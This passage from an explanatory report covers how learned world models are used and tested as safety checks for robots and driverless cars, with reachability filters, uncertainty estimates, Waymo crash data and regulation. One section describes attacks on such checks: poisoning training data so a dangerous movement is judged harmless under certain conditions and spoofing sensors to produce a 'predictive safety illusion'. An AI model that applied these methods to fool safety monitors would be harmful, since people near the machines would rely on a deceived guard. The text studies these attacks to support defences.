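where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a forecast is. In the corridor, $u$ is 0 when all the versions say 50–50 and 0.69 when they flatly contradict each other.

All the versions can also be wrong together. They learn from the same recordings and often share an encoder, so if the encoder has left out the child behind the linen trolley, every version will predict a clear path. A model may also predict something familiar when the situation is far from its training data. Seo and colleagues show a simulated car driving into a forbidden area that the training data never covered. The world model predicts that the car will jump out and reappear somewhere safe. Because the predicted scene looks ordinary, checking the scene alone doesn't reveal the error. In a related test, the safety filter identified 56% of unsafe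 states when its detector used only the latent state, 87% when it used the state and action together, and 95% when it used the ensemble measure.

An ensemble can also fail when the images look familiar but the physics has changed. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, put a simulated car on a slippery patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. Ensemble disagreement stayed low everywhere, including on the patch, because all the versions had learned the old speed.

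A planner makes this worse by favoring actions that the model overrates. Wang and colleagues note that a model's confidence may be accurate on average but too high for the plans the planner selects. A penalty based on disagreement between versions of the model cannot catch an action that every version overrates.

### Keeping an open bag from spilling

A penalty only makes a risky action less attractive, so a large enough reward can outweigh it. A safety filter checks whether the robot could still avoid failure after taking the proposed action, regardless of the reward.

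The calculation comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory. Let $l(z)$ be the margin from failure, which is positive while all is well and negative once the failure has happened, and let $f$ be the learned dynamics. The safety value of a state is then

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\, l(z),\ \max_a V\big(f(z,a)\big) \Big\}.$$

In a hypothetical example, a robot arm has gripped an open bag of sweets by its closed end. The bag is starting to tip, but nothing has fallen out, so $l$ is 0.6. The arm has three options.

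| Action | Safety value of the next state |
|---|---|
| Pull up sharply | −0.7 |
| Hold still | −0.1 |
| Lower the open end onto the table | 0.3 |

The best option has a value of 0.3, so $V = \min\{0.6,\ 0.3\} = 0.3$, and the spill is still avoidable. After a sharp pull, the margin might still be 0.5 because no sweet has yet left the bag. But every action now ends in a spill, so $V$ is already −0.7. The formula uses a minimum so that $V$ reflects the worst moment, whereas with an ordinary sum of rewards, ten good seconds would make up for one spill. It uses a maximum on the assumption that the robot will take the action that best avoids a spill.

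In use, the filter allows a proposed action if the safety value of the predicted next state exceeds a small threshold. Otherwise, it replaces the proposed action with the one that has the highest safety value. With a threshold of 0.2, it would block both the pull and holding still.

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built such a filter for a real robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. Equations for sweets sliding inside a soft bag are hard to write, so the team learned every part of the filter from camera images. They trained the world model on 1,300 recordings, of which 1,000 showed random movements, 150 showed the arm lifting the bag safely and 150 showed spills. People labelled the frames with visible spills, and a small network learned $l$ from these labels. Reinforcement learning inside the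 world model then approximated $V$, using a version of the formula that discounts later steps so that training converges.

The filter was tested on a policy deliberately trained to make mistakes. In its training demonstrations, a person lifted the bag by its closed end while a hidden seal kept the sweets in. With the seal gone, the policy spilled sweets in 73.4% of 15 runs without the filter and 26.4%, or four runs, with it. In three of those four runs, only one sweet fell out. A well-trained policy spilled a single sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not interfere with it. The filter also slowed or blocked a human operator who tried to jerk the bag upwards.

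The filter still worked with green and purple Skittles bags and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with bags of Classic and Peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. With the Classic bag, it intervened before the spill but too late to prevent it. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder represented the new bags as similar to familiar ones, but the learned dynamics did not match how the new bags move. This is a problem for safety because the robot has no visual cue that its predictions no longer apply.

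Gaps in the training data can make the filter too cautious as well as too permissive. When the researchers trained a simulated car's world model on data without right turns, the filter treated positions as unrecoverable if the car could escape only by turning right. They also state that the filter can protect only against outcomes the model can predict, so the training data must include some failures. As with CureWM, developers can safely collect examples of failures involving objects, but not ones involving distracted visitors.

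### Treating the unfamiliar as a failure

Seo and colleagues extended the filter so that leaving familiar territory counts as a failure in itself. They replace the margin with

$$\tilde l(z,u) = \min\big\{\, l(z),\ \kappa\,(\epsilon - u) \big\},$$

which turns negative either when the model predicts a known failure or when the ensemble's uncertainty $u$ exceeds a limit $\epsilon$. The constant $\kappa$ sets the scale. Because the recursion looks ahead, the robot learns to avoid situations that would lead it into unfamiliar ones.

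The table compares filters on a simulated arm across 1,000 starting positions. The arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Neither | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Based on COMBO's cautious values | 47% | 41% | 12% | 54.8% |
| Nakamura and colleagues' filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
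| Seo and colleagues, all ensemble variance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 50.9% |
| Seo and colleagues, lack of knowledge only | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |

The filter based on COMBO replaced more than half of all actions but did not reduce failures compared with using no filter. Frequent intervention is therefore not enough if the filter cannot identify which situations to avoid. The version that counted every kind of uncertainty had the fewest failures, but the arm often ran out of time. The version that counted only uncertainty from missing knowledge had the best overall results, though it still failed in one run out of five.

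Seo and colleagues tested the two filters on a real robot arm with the block-stacking game Jenga. They replayed 50 recorded sequences of movements that had brought the tower down, letting one filter or the other intervene. The tower fell less often with the uncertainty-aware filter. The replayed movements did not react to the tower or the filter, so this was an easier test than a planner searching for high scores would be.

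The limit $\epsilon$ strongly affects how many unsafe states the filter recognises. In the test with the simulated car and the uncovered forbidden area, raising it by 0.3 cut the share recognised from 95% to 43%. The researchers set the limit by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses held-out recordings. For Jenga, they used 30 such recordings to choose the limit. With a probability of at least 90%, a new run of the familiar kind would stay below this limit for at least 90% of its steps. This guarantee limits false alarms, but not how often a dangerous, unfamiliar situation goes unnoticed, since nobody has a representative sample of situations that have never come up.

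### Becoming cautious after a surprise

Cao and Bansal's filter uses evidence that an ensemble lacks, namely what happened next. At each step it compares the latent state $\hat z_t$ that the model predicted with the state $z_t$ that the encoder infers from the new camera image. Recent errors determine a radius $q$, and the filter judges the next action by the worst safety value within that radius of the prediction:

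$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1}) = \min_{\|z-\hat z_{t+1}\|\le q} V(z).$$

When the simulated car reached the slippery patch, prediction errors rose, the radius grew, and the filter steered away early enough to miss an obstacle. The filters by Nakamura and colleagues and by Seo and colleagues did not prevent a crash. Cao and Bansal report that their method also significantly reduced failures on hardware.

They prove a limit on how often the error exceeds the radius, but it is loose over short periods. For a target rate $\alpha$ and an adjustment speed $\eta$, the limit includes the term

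$$r_T = \frac{\max(\alpha,\,1-\alpha)+\eta}{T\eta}$$

after $T$ steps. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.05$, this adds 19 percentage points after 100 steps, which is under seven seconds at 15 steps a second. After 1,000 steps it adds 1.9. And the limit concerns prediction errors, not collisions.

The method also works only if a small prediction error comes before a dangerous one. A slippery patch gives the car a few metres of warning, but when a child steps out from behind a trolley, the first error may come too late to prevent an accident. If the encoder leaves the child out of the latent state, the prediction and the observation will match, so the radius will not grow.

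### Limits on speed, force and distance

Unlike the filters described so far, which all use the world model, a speed limit in the motor controller applies to every plan regardless of the model's predictions. Halving a robot's speed cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter. A force limit similarly restricts how hard an arm can press against a person, regardless of what the planner has identified there.

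Developers can add a separate distance sensor that stops the robot when anyone comes too close. If the robot moves at speed $v$, reacts after $t_r$ seconds and brakes at a rate $b$, and a person approaches at up to $v_h$, it must begin to react at a distance of

$$S = v_h\Big(t_r + \frac{v}{b}\Big) + v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

Suppose a hospital robot travels at 1.2 metres per second, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared. It needs a gap of 2.1 metres to stop before reaching a person who walks towards it at 1.4 metres per second. At half the speed, it needs 1.1 metres. The calculation relies on the fastest the person is likely to move, not on a guess about what they intend. For a child running at 3 metres per second, the robot would need 3.7 metres at full speed.

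Under such limits, the robot would have to slow to about 0.2 metres per second to pass within half a metre of the woman, and it would hardly move in a busy corridor. The limits also cover only some kinds of harm. An arm moving gently can spill boiling water over a patient without exceeding any limit on force or speed.

A second sensor helps less the more often it fails at the same time as the first. If each misses one person in 1,000 and the misses are unrelated, both miss one person in a million. If the second also fails in a tenth of the cases where the first does, both miss one person in 10,000. Two cameras dazzled by the same window, or two networks trained on the same footage, may be closer to the second case. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, therefore recommends monitors that are independent of the world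 model. It also suggests checking sensor data for consistency across sensors and with physical constraints before the world model uses it.

### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping a machine can also be dangerous. In the example with the sweets, holding still would have caused a spill. Nakamura and colleagues describe the same problem with the real bag, where the sweets will fall after a sharp enough pull whether or not the robot slows down. A car that halts on a railway crossing or in a fast motorway lane avoids one danger but creates another. A legged robot may need its motors to stay upright, and an arm that loses power may drop what it is carrying or keep someone's hand trapped.

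Developers therefore have to choose a safe state for each task and make sure the machine can still reach it. For the arm with the bag, that might mean setting the open end down before switching off. More elaborate fallbacks rely more on predictions. A car, for example, might have to drive on to the hard shoulder, which requires working sensors and some confidence about what the traffic will do.

Seo and colleagues' filter stops the robot only as a last resort. If the proposed action looks unsafe, the filter tries its backup action. If the ensemble is too uncertain about the backup as well, the robot halts and asks a person for help. In their Jenga tests, the arm carried on when a block had a different colour but halted when the view differed greatly from the training images. Halting suits an arm above a table because it can usually wait there without hurting anyone.

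A human supervisor can understand situations that no sensor or recording covers, but needs time to react. A robot moving at 1.2 metres per second travels another 2.4 metres if the supervisor takes two seconds to notice a problem and respond. Liu and colleagues also warn that people tend to trust plausible pictures too much. A supervisor who sees a realistic prediction of a clear corridor may feel less need to check the real one.

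When a person can take over, designers must decide whether the person or the filter has final authority. In the Skittles experiment, the filter rightly overrode a careless human operator. But if a person takes over because the filter is wrong, the filter must not be able to override her, and then nothing catches her mistakes.

### A guard that can be deceived

A world model that checks actions can protect a system, but it can also be attacked. Liu and colleagues call the result of a successful attack a "predictive safety illusion", in which the model wrongly predicts a harmless outcome and the system acts on that prediction. The separate policy that chooses actions may have worked correctly until then, and engineers may have accepted a riskier policy because they trusted the check.

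Attackers could tamper with the training data so that the model learns to treat a dangerous movement as harmless under certain conditions. If developers then used that model to generate practice data for other robots, those robots could learn the same error. Once the model is in use, attackers could also manipulate what the sensors pick up, and the filter would then calculate correctly from a false starting point. Liu and colleagues add that an attacker might change the rules by which a system judges outcomes, or make the system overconfident.

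There is still little evidence that such attacks cause physical harm through a world model. Liu and colleagues find no reusable benchmark that measures a world model's predictions under attack. Public benchmarks also do not record a checker's prediction, its decision and the outcome, which researchers would need to count how often an action judged safe turned out to be unsafe. Studies of tampered training data mostly use their own set-ups, so their results are hard to compare.

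Wang and colleagues, who reviewed 163 works, propose that researchers report an attack at the furthest point where they demonstrated an effect, whether that was the prediction, the plan, the movement, or actual safety. Distorting a predicted image does not show that anyone can control the robot. Claims about defences need the same care, because a defence that withstands one fixed attack may fail against an attacker who knows how the defence works.

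A small experiment by Parmar shows why results may not carry over between models. He disturbed the first observation and compared the resulting error one step later with the error in a model without memory. The error was 2.26 times as large in one recurrent world model, but only 0.65 times as large in a model with random latent states. Further training on disturbed inputs reduced the recurrent model's figure by 59.5%. On a real DreamerV3 model, he confirmed only that the chosen actions shifted somewhat, which does not show that a robot would hurt someone.

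### Could a proof replace the estimates?

In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a more ambitious approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their design has three parts. A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that world model. Other people could check the proof without trusting the system or its developers. For a policy $\pi$ and a world model $M$, the proof might establish that

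$$P_M(\text{harm} \mid \pi) \le \delta.$$

A proof would be much stronger than a test because it would cover every situation the world model allows, including those that engineers didn't think of and those that a planner might find by searching for loopholes.

Critics' main objection concerns the subscript $M$, which marks that the proof covers harm in the model rather than harm to people in the real world. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for their filter. Even a perfect solution of the recursion would only ensure that the robot avoids failure "in its representation of the world". Their own version offers no formal assurance, because the model, the spill detector and the safety value may each contain errors.

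The gap can be put in numbers. Let $d_t$ be the average difference at step $t$ between the real and modelled probabilities of what follows, measured as the largest difference for any event. Over $T$ steps, the real risk satisfies

$$P_{\text{world}}(\text{harm} \mid \pi) \le \delta + \sum_{t=1}^{T} d_t .$$

Suppose a verifier proves a risk of one in a million per hour for a robot that takes 15 steps a second, or 54,000 an hour. If the model is off by one part in a billion at each step, the errors could add up to 54 in a million over the hour. No proof inside $M$ can establish how small $d_t$ is. Engineers have to estimate it from observations of the real world, and rare events and changing behaviour make this as difficult as they make any other estimate.

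Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much assurance each could support. They put a trained black-box simulator near the bottom and models that experts can read and audit higher up, and they do not claim that a trained video model would be good enough. Their best answer to the objection is to use a model that allows for more than will happen. The stopping-distance formula is a small example. It allows for the woman walking straight at the robot at full speed, so a proof based on it also holds if she walks more slowly. But a robot that allows for everything anyone could do has the freezing robot problem, and narrowing the possibilities means relying on predictions about people again.

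The specification can be wrong too, for instance if it forbids touching people but not frightening them out of the way. No one can yet produce these proofs for the large generative models that developers now build. Liu and colleagues list verifying generated futures at scale as an open problem in the field.

The same objection applies to speed limits and distance sensors, which give estimates of risk, not guarantees. If a wet floor halves the robot's braking rate, its stopping distance at 1.2 metres per second grows from 0.7 to 1.2 metres, not counting how far the woman walks in the meantime. Brakes also wear, and a sensor may miss dark clothing. But these safeguards rely on few assumptions, and an engineer can measure them without putting anyone at risk, by braking on a wet floor in an empty corridor or holding dark cloth in front of the scanner. Nobody can list the assumptions inside a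 video model in the same way. For now, a verifier is therefore most useful on the small program that enforces the speed limit and the stopping distance. A proof can rule out software faults in that program, leaving only physical quantities for engineers to measure.

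## What do test results show about the street and the home?

Engineers can measure a robot's brakes in an empty corridor, but they cannot measure how the whole machine will behave around people in the same way. A hospital or regulator has to judge that from several kinds of test results. Ranked roughly from weakest to strongest, the evidence a developer may offer includes realistic predicted videos, accurate predictions of stored recordings, a high success rate in simulation, trials with a physical machine, and a record of supervised use in public.

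### Five kinds of evidence

| Kind of evidence | What a good result shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic video | The model can draw believable scenes | Whether the scenes follow from the robot's actions |
| Accurate prediction of recordings | The model predicts what followed the actions that people took | What would follow other actions |
| Success in simulation | The policy copes when its actions change what it observes next | Whether the real world responds as the simulation does |
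| Controlled physical trials | The machine works with real sensors, motors and objects | How it handles rare situations and people who are not part of a test |
| Supervised use in public | The machine and its supervisor together cope with ordinary conditions | How the machine would do alone, and which harms are too rare to have appeared |

Yu and colleagues argue that researchers should judge a world model by the decisions it supports if developers present it as a guide for a robot's actions. They accept video quality as a measure for a model that makes films. They sort published tests into eight levels. The lowest four check whether a prediction looks real, matches recordings, fits the instruction and obeys physics. The fifth checks whether changing the action changes the outcome correctly, which they consider a strong candidate for the minimum requirement. The top three check whether the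 model predicts success and failure, whether it ranks policies correctly, and whether using it improves decisions.

Good results at a low level do not guarantee good results at a higher one. Yu and colleagues cite WorldArena, a benchmark that measures both how a model's videos look and how useful they are for training, testing and planning. The two measures ranked the models differently. Another benchmark, RoboWM-Bench, converts generated videos into robot movements and checks whether they complete the task. Video quality did not reliably predict whether they would.

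Even a robot's success in the real world says only a limited amount about its world model, because the result also depends on the reward predictor, the training method and the choice of data. Yu and colleagues surveyed about forty works that come closest to using world models for decisions. Many reported only the accuracy on recordings and the final success of the policy. About a dozen checked whether the model ranked policies correctly, and almost none measured what Yu and colleagues call the exploitability gap. In symbols, this is

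$$\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi),$$

where $\hat\pi$ is a policy tuned to do well in the model, $\hat J$ is its predicted score and $J$ is its real score. In Ha and Schmidhuber's video game, the gap at the lowest temperature was 2,086 − 193 = 1,893 time steps. A developer who uses the model only to compare policies trained elsewhere would miss this gap, since those policies have not searched for the model's mistakes.

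Crash rates from supervised driving do not show how often a car would crash without a safety driver. If the driver prevents 95% of the crashes the car would otherwise have, one crash per million supervised miles corresponds to 20 per million miles without the driver. Counting the driver's interventions does not give the unsupervised rate either, because some of them were unnecessary. Developers can simulate what the car would have done if nobody had taken over, but the result again depends on the simulator.

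All five kinds of evidence also apply only to the conditions they came from. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, separates prediction from assurance, which means justifying confidence that a system will stay acceptably safe. Suppose engineers have tested a car only in clear weather. When fog comes in, the car has to detect that the test conditions no longer hold and determine a safe speed. A world model may have learned that fog is associated with collisions but have no representation of where the test results stop being valid.

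### The circular test

A simulated test can also repeat mistakes from training. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a learned model that underestimates the risk of skidding in rain. A car trained in that model may learn to drive too fast, and it will still score well if it is tested in the same model.

A car travelling at speed $v$ needs a braking distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g},$$

where $\mu$ is the friction between tyres and road and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose the model treats a wet road as having $\mu = 0.7$ when the true value is 0.4. At 50 km/h, the car then needs 14 metres to stop in the model and 25 metres on the road. The car learns to start braking 16 metres before a crossing, and in every simulated test it stops with two metres to spare. On the real road, it reaches the crossing at about 30 km/h.

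More simulated runs would not reveal the error, because they would all use the same wrong friction. A second model might not reveal it either if it learned from the same recordings. Most recorded drivers slow down in rain, so the footage contains few skids from which a model could learn the true friction.

One braking test on a wet track would expose this mistake, but mistakes about people are harder to detect. If the model overestimates how readily pedestrians step back from an approaching car, a track test with dummies cannot reveal the error, because dummies do not step back. Engineers can make the test less circular by holding back recordings from some cities, or by using a simulator that another team built from other data. Above all, they can run a sample of the simulated tests on a physical machine and compare the results.

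### Dangers that nobody can stage

Simulation remains necessary despite this problem, because testers cannot send real children into the road to find out how late a car brakes. A simulator can run that scene a thousand times, change only the rain or the child's speed, and repeat the whole set before every software update.

A simulator is better at finding faults than at showing that there are none. If a simulated robot drops a knife near someone's hand, engineers can try the same movement on the real machine with a rubber knife. Checking a false alarm this way takes an afternoon. If the simulated robot never drops the knife, the real robot may be safe, or the simulator may be unable to show the accident, as several video models were in the ICAT tests.

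In February 2026, Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model, a simulator built on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general world model, which was trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to simulate the output of its cars' cameras and lidar (laser sensors that measure distance). Engineers can change the weather, the road layout, the traffic lights and how other road users behave, or describe a new scene in words. The published examples include a tornado, a flooded street, a truck facing the wrong way and blocking the road, and an elephant. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam video into what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded.

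Waymo argues for starting from general video because a simulator trained only on a company's own driving has little data on events its cars have never met. But the rarer the event, the fewer real recordings there are to check the simulation against, so Waymo can rarely compare a simulated lidar scan of a tornado with a real one. The announcement contains no figures on how closely the simulations match reality, for tornadoes or for ordinary traffic.

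Engineers can also use the model to ask "what if" questions about a recorded drive, such as whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. The answer may depend on how a cyclist would have reacted, and a convincing video of her braking is not evidence that she would have braked. According to the announcement, the driving software both learns to master difficult situations in simulation and is benchmarked for safety there, so it matters here too how independent the training is from the test.

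### How well did simulated robots match real ones?

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin, Du and colleagues, 2025) compares simulated tests of robot arms with more than 1,600 trials on real robots. The comparison used eight versions of a policy and five tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. The researchers adapted the company's Veo 2 video generator to predict the views of four cameras around a two-armed robot. The simulator generates the next images from the current ones and the robot's planned movements, and the policy uses them to choose its next movements, so the test is closed-loop. People judged whether each simulated episode had succeeded.

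In familiar scenes, the simulator ranked the eight versions accurately, and its predicted success rates rose and fell with the real ones, but the predicted rates were too low. For example, if three policies succeed 40%, 60% and 80% of the time and a simulator predicts 20%, 30% and 40%, the order and the correlation are perfect even though each prediction is half the actual rate. Developers can use such a simulator to choose the best policy, but a hospital can't use it to estimate how often that policy will fail.

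The researchers also edited photographs of the scenes to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. They then built the edited scenes on real tables. For the policy that had done best in familiar scenes, the simulator correctly predicted that extra toys would matter least, a new background more, and a new object most. One of their measures of ranking errors is

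$$\mathrm{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j\,|R_i - R_j|\,\mathbb{1}[\text{simulator orders } i \text{ and } j \text{ wrongly}],$$

where $R_i$ is the real success rate in condition $i$. It takes the worst mistake involving each condition and averages them, so 0 is perfect. The result was 0.06, and the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.86. With so few conditions, though, a correlation of that size is only moderate evidence. Comparing policies was hardest with new objects, because all the policies did badly with them.

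This simulator underestimated success, while the models in MiraBench tended to overestimate it. Its low average doesn't show that it can predict accidents. In one clip, an object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling something else. An error like this can make a task that would have succeeded fail in the simulation, without helping the simulator show a real accident.

To test safety, the researchers had other AI models write and screen scenes that contain a hazard and an ambiguous request. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it closed it with a pair of scissors inside. The researchers then rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way. This is good evidence that a learned simulator can find real dangers before anyone gets hurt. But the published cases are only examples,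 so they do not show how many dangers the simulator missed.

Each simulated episode lasted eight seconds, and Choromanski and colleagues have not yet reached their goal of episodes lasting a minute or more. World Labs makes a stronger claim for its own system. Its *Real-to-sim-to-real (R2S2R) as a scalable engine* (2026) reports that when a simulated and a real robot packed a box using the same sequence of movements, their motion and outcomes closely matched. The company had first scanned the robot, the objects and the surroundings, so the match holds for a place it had already captured. The movements were also fixed in advance. In closed loop, where the robot chooses its movements based on what it sees, a small difference in what it sees could lead it to choose a different movement.

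### How much use does rare harm require?

Physical trials avoid the simulator's errors, but it takes a great many of them to say anything about rare harm. Suppose a machine causes a certain harm with probability $p$ in each trial, independently of the others. The chance of getting through $n$ trials without harm is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

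$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If 1,600 trials had passed without an injury, the true injury rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,600, or about one in 530. At that rate, a robot that hands someone a cup ten times a day could cause an injury about every two months.

Road deaths are far rarer. In the United States, about 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below that, a fleet would need

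$$\frac{3}{1.2/100\ \text{million}} = 250\ \text{million miles}$$

without a single death. A test fleet of 100 cars that each covered 50,000 miles a year would need 50 years. One death would raise the requirement to about 395 million miles, because the bound for one event is 4.7 divided by $n$ instead of 3.

Software updates complicate this calculation. If a company drives the 250 million miles with 25 successive versions, each version has only 10 million. If a version has no deaths in its 10 million miles, that record alone can't rule out a death rate 25 times that of human drivers. Combining the miles assumes that no update made the car much more dangerous than earlier versions.

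Safety is harder to show in homes than on the street because there is no agreed injury rate to beat. Suppose a regulator accepts one serious injury in 10,000 years of robot use. To show that its robots meet this limit, a company would need 30,000 robot-years without a serious injury. That would take a year in 30,000 homes, or three centuries in 100. If only one home in ten has a toddler, those homes would contribute 3,000 robot-years, enough to show only that the rate there is no higher than one serious injury in 1,000 years. Injuries at home may also go unreported. If half went unreported, the company would need twice as many homes.

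Developers can get answers sooner by counting milder events, such as dropped objects and unplanned contact for robots, or crashes with injuries for cars. These counts are a guide to severe harm only if a machine that causes fewer mild events also causes fewer severe ones. That may not be true of a machine that fails in different ways from people. A robot could handle cups more gently than a nurse and still, on rare occasions, fail to detect a person lying on the floor.

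### The record of driverless cars

Waymo has the largest published safety record, covering 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compiles the figures itself from crash reports that NHTSA requires it to file. It publishes the underlying data, and its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals. It compares its record with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas, weighted towards the districts where its cars drive most.

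The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, compiled the separate comparison mentioned earlier. The comparison covers roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

| Outcome | Compiled by | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with serious injury or death | Waymo | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
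| Crash with any reported injury | Waymo | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Crash with an airbag deployed in any vehicle | Waymo | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Crashes in the IIHS study | IIHS | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The first row is based on about three crashes; human drivers would have had about 58. Even with so few crashes, the difference is too large to be luck. By the same method as before, the 95% upper bound for three events in 271.3 million miles is about 0.03 per million miles, a seventh of the human rate. The row combines serious injuries with deaths, so it does not give the number of deaths that the earlier calculation requires.

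The comparison has other uncertainties. If Waymo can't obtain the police report on a severe crash, it marks the severity as unknown, which could make its figure too low. People don't report every crash, and Waymo corrects the human figure for this in the second row but not in the first or third, which probably makes Waymo look worse by comparison. The human group includes drunk drivers and old cars, so the figures show an improvement on present traffic, not on a sober driver in a new car. The benchmark leaves out freeways, and none of the cities has much snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also point to the cars' reliance on roads mapped in advance.

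The improvement is uneven. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 for human drivers. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes, whoever was at fault. Results may also vary between cities. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) describes Austin as the exception to the IIHS result, but Waymo's data show 84% fewer injury crashes there.

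Crash counts are easy to misread without mileage. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes in California in 2026, up to 19 November. To judge safety from that figure, one would also need to know Waymo's share of the miles driven. Enrico's *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, while the rate per mile fell.

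### What the crash rates leave out

A self-driving system with a low crash rate can still have a dangerous weakness. In November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars repeatedly drove into active construction zones, calling these operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway driving across the country. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company also filed two recalls.

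One recall concerns closed freeway lanes. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), which summarises the filings, reports 11 incidents between 1 October and 9 November and 4,488 affected vehicles. None of the incidents led to a collision, so injury statistics omit them, and Waymo's human benchmark also excludes freeways. The department's alarm and Waymo's figures can both be justified, because a worker who jumps out of the way of a car has been in danger even if no injury is recorded.

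The other recall followed a crash in May at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. An officer signalled the car to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward into another vehicle. A human driver would have assumed the instruction still applied. The crash resembles the failures of video models that lose track of hidden objects, but the published accounts do not identify which part of the software was responsible. The fault may have had nothing to do with a learned world model.

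NHTSA is also examining whether a software update in late 2025 failed to cure another fault, in which Waymo's cars drove past school buses that had their red lights flashing. By Waymo's own account, the update was already in place when most of these violations occurred. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, and two federal agencies are investigating.

For the same reason, nobody can credit the low crash rates to the Waymo World Model. Waymo's cars had already driven nearly 200 million of their 271 million miles when the company announced the model, and Waymo has published no comparison of driving software developed with and without it. The crash record is evidence about the whole service, including its sensors, maps and choice of streets.

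No comparable public record seems to exist for general-purpose robots. The Google DeepMind comparison is large for robot research, but if its 1,600 real trials lasted eight seconds each, like the simulated ones, they total about three and a half hours. A useful record would include how many hours the robots worked near people, who lived or worked there, how often a remote operator stepped in, and how many injuries and near misses occurred. It would also need a baseline. For a robot that carries hot drinks on a hospital ward, this could be the rate at which staff spill them on patients. For a household robot, the fair baseline might be a home helper or no help at all, and the choice could change whether the robot appears safer.

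### What authorities require in late 2026

The law on both kinds of machine mostly predates learned world models. Under the European Union's AI Act, high-risk systems include AI safety components of products that already need an outside safety assessment. Developers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible. These duties begin in December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products. For cars, the Act leaves the details to the law on vehicle approval.

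Robots sold in the EU must also comply with machinery law. In January 2027, the new Machinery Regulation will replace the Machinery Directive and require an outside body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. This rule would cover a learned safety filter that keeps training in use, but not a hand-written speed limiter. It is less clear whether it covers a filter that stops learning before the robot goes on sale.

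No US federal agency approves driving software before companies use it. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, which mostly concern equipment such as brakes and lights. Once the software is in use, NHTSA collects crash reports, opens investigations and presses for recalls. States decide whether driverless cars may operate on their roads, which is how California could bar Waymo from its freeways.

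Many other countries approve vehicles before sale under shared United Nations rules. UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that keep their lane by themselves on motorways. A broader UN regulation for automated driving, which working groups had drafted by early 2026, calls for a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough), audits, physical tests and monitoring in use. Since 2022, EU rules for fully automated vehicles have required manufacturers that rely on simulation to show that it is credible. This requirement directly addresses the circular test, although what counts as credible for a learned video model is still unsettled.

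Humanoid robots fit poorly into existing standards. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots and ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, but neither focuses on two-legged machines that may fall on someone when they lose power. ISO has been developing another standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to balance actively, but it is limited to industrial robots and would not cover humanoids in homes.

### Who is liable, and who may test?

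When a machine with a world model injures someone, several companies may have contributed. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car that misreads a construction zone. The deployer may have used it outside the setting where it was tested, the operator may have lacked the information to override it, or the hardware supplier may have chosen sensors that the model could not handle. None of this removes responsibility, but it makes the harm harder to trace to one party's mistake.

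One proposal is to keep a time-stamped record of what the system perceived, what state it inferred and what it did. For a planner, investigators would also need the predicted outcomes of the actions it considered. Without these, they could not tell a wrong prediction from a badly chosen objective. The EU's new Product Liability Directive also makes it easier for injured people to prove their claims. For products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, it counts software as a product and lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove.

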